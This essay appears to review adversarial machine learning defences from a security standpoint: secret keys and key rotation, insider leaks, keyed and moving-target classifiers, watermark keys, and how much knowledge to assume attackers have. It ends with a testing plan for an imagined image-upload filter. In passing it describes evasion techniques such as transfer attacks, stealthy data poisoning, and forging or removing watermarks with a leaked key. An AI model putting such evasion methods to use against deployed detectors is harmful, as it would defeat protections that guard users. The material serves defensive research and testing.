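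Some of Jiao and colleagues' other results are less useful. They prove that the probability of a careless insider doesn't affect the defender's best strategy, but this is because careless insiders in the model have no costs or rewards and so drop out of the calculation. RAND's experts, however, were particularly worried about careless disclosure. Jiao and colleagues also find that a higher rotation cost can sometimes leave the defender better off, because a malicious insider then has less to steal. This holds only for a limited range of insider costs, which a company would be unlikely to know.

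Companies rarely know how often their keys are stolen. *When to Reset Your Keys* studies a version of FlipIt in which the defender must learn about the attacker from limited and delayed feedback. This is more realistic than assuming a known theft rate, but a company may wait a long time before it has seen enough leaks to learn from.

FlipIt also assumes that a new key puts the defender back in full control, but attacks built on the old version of a machine-learning defence may still work. If a share $\tau$ of them do, the protected share falls from $x$ to about $(1-\tau)x$. Surviving attacks therefore do the same kind of damage as the insider's leaks, and rotating keys faster doesn't reduce $\tau$.

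### A different key for each product or device

Before MaungMaung and colleagues proposed a separate key for every device, two other teams had suggested similar schemes.

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, proposed a detector that could work this way. A neural network computes many intermediate values, called activations, on the way to its answer. The owner measures their usual range, chooses limits, and retrains the network with a penalty for exceeding them:

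$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \sum_{n} f_t(A_n).$$

Here $A_n$ holds the activations for training example $n$, $f_t$ measures how far they break the limits, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. After training, ordinary inputs rarely break the limits, so the system flags any input that does. The secret key consists of the chosen activations and their limits. The check adds almost no computation, so it suits cheap devices.

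Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could sell one version to the public and another to industry, and state that attacks developed on the first would not work on the second. They didn't test this, but they did compare three sets of limits using handwritten digits. The three detected 94%, 92% and 61% of projected gradient descent attacks, so a company that changed its key could end up with a much weaker one. None detected more than 12% of attacks by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The researchers accept that attacks that refine an input over many steps can break their defence, and recommend using it against simple attacks that need little computation.

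*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a defence in which each device creates its own secret models. It assumes that an attacker can get the factory's model and training data, for instance from a disgruntled or tricked employee. Each device therefore produces 20 different models by repeatedly adding random noise to the factory model's weights and retraining it. The device flags an input if the models disagree and returns the majority answer. The factory never holds the finished models, so its staff can't leak them.

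Creating 20 small road-sign classifiers took about 45 minutes on an embedded computer of the kind a car might carry, so a car could do this overnight while charging. But the manufacturer can't inspect each car's models before they go into use, and a fault in one car may be hard to reproduce.

Attacks built on the factory model still fooled a single new model 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the dataset. With 20 models, the best settings stopped about 98% of attacks on both road signs and CIFAR-10. These attacks made the smallest change that would fool the factory model, and Song and colleagues found that larger changes transferred more often. An attacker who knows the method can also train 20 models of their own and search for an input that fools them all.

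False alarms are also a problem. On road signs, the system could stop nearly all attacks if it asked the driver to check 4% of harmless signs and the driver always answered correctly.

### Whether old attacks survive a new version

One test of retraining outside image classification involved Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the weights it used in Gmail, so anyone could study the deployed model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured what would happen if Google replaced the model.

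Retraining from a different random starting point made attacks built on a single model less effective. With ten bytes of a file changed, these attacks worked 90% of the time on the model they were built on and 35% of the time on another. But when the attacker trained more models and built attacks against all of them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that some attacks need only the target model's training data, which is often public, and not its weights or outputs. This is a serious problem for any rotation scheme that only retrains the model, because new weights may not repair the damage done by an insider who leaks the data.

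Nasr and colleagues had more success with a key. They scrambled the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before passing them to the model. They then assumed the attacker had 512 models, each with a different key, and built attacks to fool all of them at once. Even attacks that changed 50 bytes fooled a model with a new key only about 20% of the time. The studies of keyed image classifiers lack this kind of joint test. The keyed model did well enough for Google to deploy it in Gmail.

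They used only one round because more rounds made the model much less accurate. They suspect the method works because file types differ so much, and don't know whether it would work on harder tasks. Someone with full access to the deployed system, including the key, could still defeat the method.

In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) tested a defence that regularly replaces its models. The system holds ten models, each made by adding noise to the weights of the same base model and retraining it on rotated, shifted or otherwise altered pictures. It trains some of the ten against adversarial examples and sends suspicious inputs to those. After 1,000 queries, it discards all ten and switches to another ten prepared in advance.

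Attacks built by querying the first pool were tested on the next four. Of the attacks that had worked on the first pool, about 87% failed on later ones for handwritten digits, but only about 21% failed for CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 is a better guide to real photographs, renewing the pool made only a small part of what the attacker had learned useless. However, the perturbation budget of 0.3 was very large, at about 77 steps on the 255-step colour scale, and fewer attacks might survive with a smaller one.

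Renewing the pool every 1,000 queries could also take a lot of computing power. Amich and colleagues require the stock of prepared pools to last at least as long as it takes to train a new pool. For example, if a service answers 100 queries a second, each pool lasts ten seconds. If a new pool takes an hour to train, the service needs 360 pools in stock and has to train 360 at once to keep up. A busy service would have to answer far more queries between renewals than the experiment did.

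*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) applies a similar idea to malware detection by switching between different kinds of model. In most of the tests, the attacker has the training data and knows which features the detector uses, but doesn't know which models the system contains. Rashid and Such compare this level of access to an insider threat or a data leak. Those results therefore apply to an insider who leaks the data, but not to one who leaks which models are in the system.

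### Watermarks and text already published

Text watermarks show that a key can be quick to replace and still impossible to retire. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text its language model wrote. In a common design, the key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary the model should favour for the next word. The company can later count how many favoured words a text contains. For a text of $T$ words with $g$ favoured ones, it computes

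$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

An ordinary 200-word text should contain about 100 favoured words, which gives a $z$ near zero. If 140 of the 200 words are favoured, $z$ is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in only about one in 100 million texts.

The company can change this key at once without retraining the model, because the key affects only how the system picks words. But text already published still carries the old pattern, and a detector with only the new key will count about 100 favoured words and miss the old pattern. The company therefore has to keep each old key for as long as it wants to recognise text generated with that key.

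A leaked key also remains useful to whoever has it. They can write something offensive that carries the company's old watermark, or reword a watermarked text until the pattern disappears. The company could trust an old watermark only if an archive shows that the text existed before the leak. Checking text against many keys also produces more false matches. If a company changes its key every month for five years, and each key wrongly matches one ordinary text in 10,000, the 60 keys together will wrongly match about one ordinary text in 170.

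A malware detector has an easier task, because it judges each file when the file arrives and doesn't need the old key afterwards.

### Protected hardware and split custody

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request without releasing it. An administrator can use the module to encrypt a file but can't copy the key onto a memory stick.

This works less well for a keyed image classifier. Anyone who can see the shuffled pictures can work out the key, so the network has to run inside the protected hardware too. Many security modules have too little computing power for that, so the owner needs a processor with a protected mode. Engineers will find faults harder to investigate there.

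Split custody means that no single person holds the whole key. The owner can generate a random string $s_1$ as long as the key $k$ and compute

$$s_2 = k \oplus s_1,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person keeps $s_1$ and another keeps $s_2$. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, but combining them in the same way restores it. If one of the two people loses their string, the key is gone, so some schemes create three shares and require any two.

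This stops one insider from taking the key out of storage. But the classifier needs the complete key to run, so someone who controls the server may be able to copy the key from its memory. The two people can also collude, which background checks make less likely but can't rule out.

Neither measure stops an authorised user from querying the defence. When Nasr and colleagues hid which parts of each file the Gmail model read, an attacker could narrow down the secret positions by submitting test files and watching the answers. Query limits slow this down, but they also restrict customers with many legitimate files to check.

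## Choosing a threat model for a deployed system

Splitting a key between two people or limiting queries makes sense only if a company has decided which attackers it wants to stop. That decision depends mostly on how much the company assumes attackers know. Academic researchers often assume that attackers know everything about a defence except its key. Many people who run detectors for a living think it wastes money to defend against such attackers, whom they never meet.

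### The case for assuming full knowledge

Carlini and colleagues want researchers to test every defence against an attacker who knows how it works. They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, because stopping that attacker is the bare minimum and doesn't suggest that the defence will survive anything else. Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against this attacker. They now regret not making this explicit, and discourage other researchers from citing the work to justify such tests.

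Their case for assuming a fully informed attacker rests partly on Kerckhoffs's argument that designs leak. They also argue that assuming such an attacker is useful for testing, even if none exists. If a system fails on one input in a billion, someone who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas someone who knows the design can search for one directly.

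Papernot also supports open design, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles for computer systems. Another is work factor, which means comparing the resources needed to get round a protection with those the attacker has. Papernot notes that most of the recent research on machine-learning security had ignored the resources an attack needs, and practitioners make the same complaint.

### What practitioners see

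Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use low-effort tricks and that companies are right to deal with those first. The team included staff from Meta and Norton, so it could describe systems that outsiders rarely see.

One of these is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the last layer examines the content, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer was responsible. Someone with a perfect copy of the content classifier would still have to get past the other three layers.

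They also examined a commercial detector that looks for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the most commonly targeted sites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had blurred the logo in 23 cases, cropped the page in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, but accept that they can't be certain.

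This sample has a serious gap because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Analysts would never have seen a malicious page that it confidently labelled harmless. The study shows that crude methods are common, but it can't establish how often attackers use sophisticated ones.

Their third case is evidence against the idea that attackers with little knowledge are weak. In a 2021 competition, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them. They couldn't see inside the detectors and received only a probability for each page they submitted. Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages. The winning team of two people used 320 queries and took 42 days, while the third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and took 12 days. A query limit is therefore a poor guide to how much work an attack takes.

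Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box attack on the model requires. Without the requirement for the model, the share rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the minimum that published black-box attacks need:

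| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

The remaining 19% didn't answer. Few companies set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks need, but these attacks would also work on any system with a higher limit or none.

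These figures describe the access that companies mean to give to third parties. The 4.1% leaves out insiders, because the questionnaire treated employees and clients separately, and it doesn't account for leaks or knowledge of a defence. Outsiders may also know more than their official access implies. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they took a model from a third party and trained it further, and an attacker may be able to get the same starting model.

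*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the practitioners' argument to network intrusion detectors. It argues that real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that companies don't design these systems for outsiders to query. Both points are reasonable for outsiders, but an engineer who leaves with a copy of the model can compute its gradients and query it outside the company.

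Knowing a system's design is also separate from computing gradients. In their study of Gmail's file-type model, Nasr and colleagues assumed that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way but pick candidate changes at random. That attacker would still benefit from knowing which parts of a file the model reads.

### What robustness costs

The practitioners' economic argument is stronger than their evidence about gradients. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't build robust models, because these make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train.

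Their simple model compares an ordinary classifier of accuracy $A$ with a robust one of accuracy $A - z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If training is free, the two cost the same when

$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

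The left side is what the robust classifier gains on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the condition reduces to $z = pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which few robust models achieve.

The acceptable loss depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 8.7 points if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A leak may also raise it by encouraging more people to attack. It can't make individual attacks more successful, because the calculation already assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier works. If attacks rise from 1% to 10% of inputs, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 9.5 points, even if a successful attack does only as much harm as an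 ordinary mistake. A company that decided against a robust model before a leak should therefore redo the calculation afterwards.

Raff and colleagues also recommend looking for protection outside the model. An upload limit or a delay before payment may stop an attack using fewer resources than retraining would, and neither lowers the classifier's accuracy.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding a design can help. If a company builds the best protection it can and then doesn't describe it, attackers first have to find out what they are facing. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which is risky and can give the owner a false sense of security.

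A company that hides its detector also gives up most of the help outsiders could provide in finding its mistakes. Software companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and cryptographers open proposed standards to public attack before adopting them.

It is hard to say how much an owner loses by keeping a system's design secret. Hall and colleagues rely largely on the security community's experience, and concede that much of it is folklore with few written records. Public scrutiny also helps only if people examine the design, and few may volunteer to examine a small firm's spam filter. A programmer can often fix a reported software bug within days, but retraining a classifier may not remove a reported weakness, and publication is less attractive when the owner can't fix what readers find.

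A company can get some scrutiny without publishing everything by hiring outside testers under a confidentiality agreement, though this adds a few more insiders. Hall and colleagues don't demand disclosure of every detail either.

### What the two sides still dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once testing and deployment are treated as separate questions. A test should find out how badly a defence can fail, so the tester needs full knowledge, whereas deciding what to spend on a deployed system depends on how likely each attacker is. Apruzzese and colleagues say that researchers are right to evaluate attackers with perfect knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues say that a spam detector whose attackers can't reach the model should be tested very differently from a self-driving car's vision. In slides for a later talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to study real systems, including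 ones with an unknown architecture and almost no query access.

The practitioners don't defend secrecy for its own sake either. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves published the outline of Facebook's four layers, and they suggest that other companies release similar diagrams.

Apruzzese and colleagues think defences that stop only uninformed attackers deserve research because such attackers are common, while Carlini and colleagues consider the result close to worthless. Stopping only these attackers does little to support a scientific claim about robustness, but a company that receives thousands of blurred logos a day still benefits from blocking them, as long as it doesn't mistake this for protection against a former employee.

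They also differ over how likely attackers are to know the design, and a company's incident records may not settle this. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by what he believes about the model, what changes he can make, and what he wants. For linear models, they prove that a defender who sees one attack and knows any two of these exactly still can't determine the third. The same odd-looking input might come from someone who knows the model well and wants something modest, or from someone with a poor copy of it and a different aim.

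Attacks on more complicated models reveal more about the attacker. In tests on synthetic data with models that included squared terms, the researchers recovered the attacker's capabilities and aims almost perfectly from several attacks. The attacker's knowledge was harder to infer, with scores between 0.02 and 0.72 on a scale where 0 is no better than the initial guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth. Even so, defences built for the inferred attacker achieved about 90% to 100% of the improvement available to someone who knew the real one. But "knowledge" here means knowledge of the model, so the experiments don't show whether a company could tell that someone had read its design document.

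### Attackers who don't know the defence

A company might hope that keeping its defence secret will protect it. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knew the model and its training data but nothing about the defence. The attacker poisoned the training data by adding false examples, to worsen the models' predictions of numbers such as house prices or loan interest rates.

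Defences against poisoning often look for training examples that don't fit. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly picks the subset of the data that the model fits best and discards the rest. The attacker doesn't have to know that the company uses TRIM. It is enough to guess that an obviously strange example will attract attention. The attack therefore maximises

$$a\,L - (1-a)\,R,$$

where $L$ is the damage to the model's predictions, $R$ is an estimate of how suspicious the false examples look, and $a$ sets the balance between them. $R$ is lowest for examples about one standard deviation above or below the line that fits the clean data. Plenty of genuine examples lie there too.

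The researchers tried this against TRIM and two other defences, Huber and SEVER, on four datasets. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth ($a = 0.1$), most defences made the predictions worse than no defence. This can happen when a defence removes the wrong data. In an illustration with artificial data, TRIM threw out several genuine examples and none of the false ones, which left the model further from the truth than if it had trained on everything.

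Stealthier false examples each do less damage, so the attacker may need to add more of them. This attacker also knew a great deal about everything except the defence. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat "unaware of the defence" as a safe assumption. Attackers can guess the general principle behind a defence, and several defences may share it. The result concerns poisoned training data for numerical predictions, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with malware detectors or image filters.

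### Knowledge and resources

Official frameworks don't settle how much knowledge to assume an attacker has, partly because NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge and RAND by their resources. An engineer who leaves knowing the whole design would rank at the top in NIST's scheme but might rank near the bottom in RAND's.

A threat model for a deployed system needs to describe both what each group of people knows about the system and what it has the resources to do with that knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest dropping labels such as "white box" and "black box" and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. They also point out that every system's own developers can see how it works. A company can therefore start with its developers and work outwards to groups that know less.

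### An image-upload filter

An imaginary marketplace bans firearm sales. Its filter first limits how quickly an account can upload pictures, then uses a vendor's tool to compare each picture with hashes of known banned pictures. Next, it shuffles small blocks of the picture according to a secret key and passes the result to a classifier trained for that key. The filter blocks pictures that score above a threshold and sends borderline ones to human reviewers.

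The replacement times below are rough guesses, except for the key's, which is based on MaungMaung and colleagues' training time.

| Part | Who knows it | How it could leak | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limits | Operations staff and users who hit them | Trial and error | Minutes |
| Hashing tool | The vendor and its other customers | A leak at any of them | Months |
| Public model behind the classifier | Machine-learning staff | A conference talk or job advert | Weeks |
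| Shuffling method | Machine-learning staff and outside testers | A design document or a departing engineer | Weeks or months |
| Thresholds | Machine-learning staff and reviewers | Memory or a screenshot | An hour, within a narrow range |
| Reviewers' guide | Reviewers and their agency | A forwarded file | Days, though the policy stays the same |
| Key | The automated training system and two custodians | A backup, log or configuration file | About a day, or minutes with a spare network ready |

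The hashing tool and the public model are the worst secrets to rely on. People outside the company know about the tool, anyone can guess the model, and both take a long time to replace. The company should assume that attackers already have them. The key is a much better secret to rely on, because few people need access to it and the company can change it quickly.

### Four levels of disclosure

The company can now measure how much it depends on each secret. It takes 400 pictures of firearms that the filter normally catches and asks testers to alter them until they pass. An alteration counts only if people can still see that the picture offers a firearm for sale. The testers get the same pictures, computing time and number of uploads at every level, so that only their knowledge of the filter changes. With 400 pictures, chance can move the measured defence success rate by about five percentage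 points either way.

In a test where the attackers know nothing about the filter, the testers have ordinary accounts and see only whether the site accepts a picture. They crop, blur or cover parts of the picture, as the phishing attackers did, and also try attacks built on public models. They must test the whole system, including the upload limits, because a real outsider faces all of it. Passing this test is only the minimum for the filter, and if it does poorly, the company has urgent problems that don't involve insiders.

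**Some components known.** The table has six parts besides the key, so there are $2^6 - 2 = 62$ ways for some but not all of them to leak. Testing them all would take too long, and most are unlikely, so the company can instead run one test for each group of people. Reviewers know the thresholds and the guide, other customers of the vendor know the hashing tool, and outside testers may know the public model and the shuffling method. The company should report the worst result as well as the average, since XEnsemble showed how much protection a partial leak can remove. The results also show whose access matters most, so the company can avoid spending money on strict controls for reviewers if their knowledge makes no difference.

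If the attacker is assumed to know **everything but the key**, the testers receive the full design, the training data and the code. They run the joint attack that the studies of keyed image classifiers left out, using ten networks with keys of their own. They try the results on five unseen networks, because a single one might be unusually weak or strong. Training all 15 takes about 900 processor-hours. They should run this test once with the upload limits and once without, because an attacker who works on a private copy may need only one upload.

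In this test, the testers also have the current key and its network. The classifier will probably fail, so the company needs to find out what the hashing tool and the reviewers still catch. It should then change the key and resubmit the pictures that got through. If many of them still pass, changing the key after a leak won't restore much protection.

Suppose the filter succeeds 96% of the time when the attacker knows nothing about it, 82% under the worst partial leak, 78% when the attacker knows everything but the key, and 9% when the attacker also knows the key. Hiding the design then accounts for 18 percentage points of protection (96% to 78%), and keeping the key secret accounts for another 69 (78% to 9%).

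The second gap gives a rough estimate of what a leaked key would cost. If people try to get $n$ altered pictures past the filter each day, and the key stays exposed for $E$ days, the number of extra pictures that get through is about

$$n\,(S_{\text{design}} - S_{\text{key}})\,E.$$

$S_{\text{design}}$ is the success rate when attackers know everything but the key, and $S_{\text{key}}$ is the rate when they also know the key. With 20 attempts a day and ten days of exposure, the leak lets through about $20 \times 0.69 \times 10 = 138$ more pictures. This is a high estimate unless someone publishes the key, because it assumes that every attacker gets it. The company can compare that harm with the cost of keeping a spare network ready.

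For most purposes, the company should judge the filter by the 78%, because it can't easily recover from losing the design. It could reasonably rely on the 96% for a filter it plans to discard after a week. Many deployed filters have no key. For those, the last two tests are the same, and any score above that test's result depends on secrecy. The same procedure suits malware detectors and the filters around language models, but their scores could fall by very different amounts.

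The company should also write down what its threat model leaves out. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers do this too rarely, and want threat models described fully enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether it is covered. For the upload filter, the threat model might cover outsiders, reviewers, the vendor's other customers, and former engineers who know everything but the key. It might exclude anyone who can still open the key store, anyone who can alter the training data, and groups that can pay for thousands of genuine accounts. If the company later gives a contractor access to the key store, the contractor falls outside the threat model, and the company has to decide whether to extend the model or withdraw the access.
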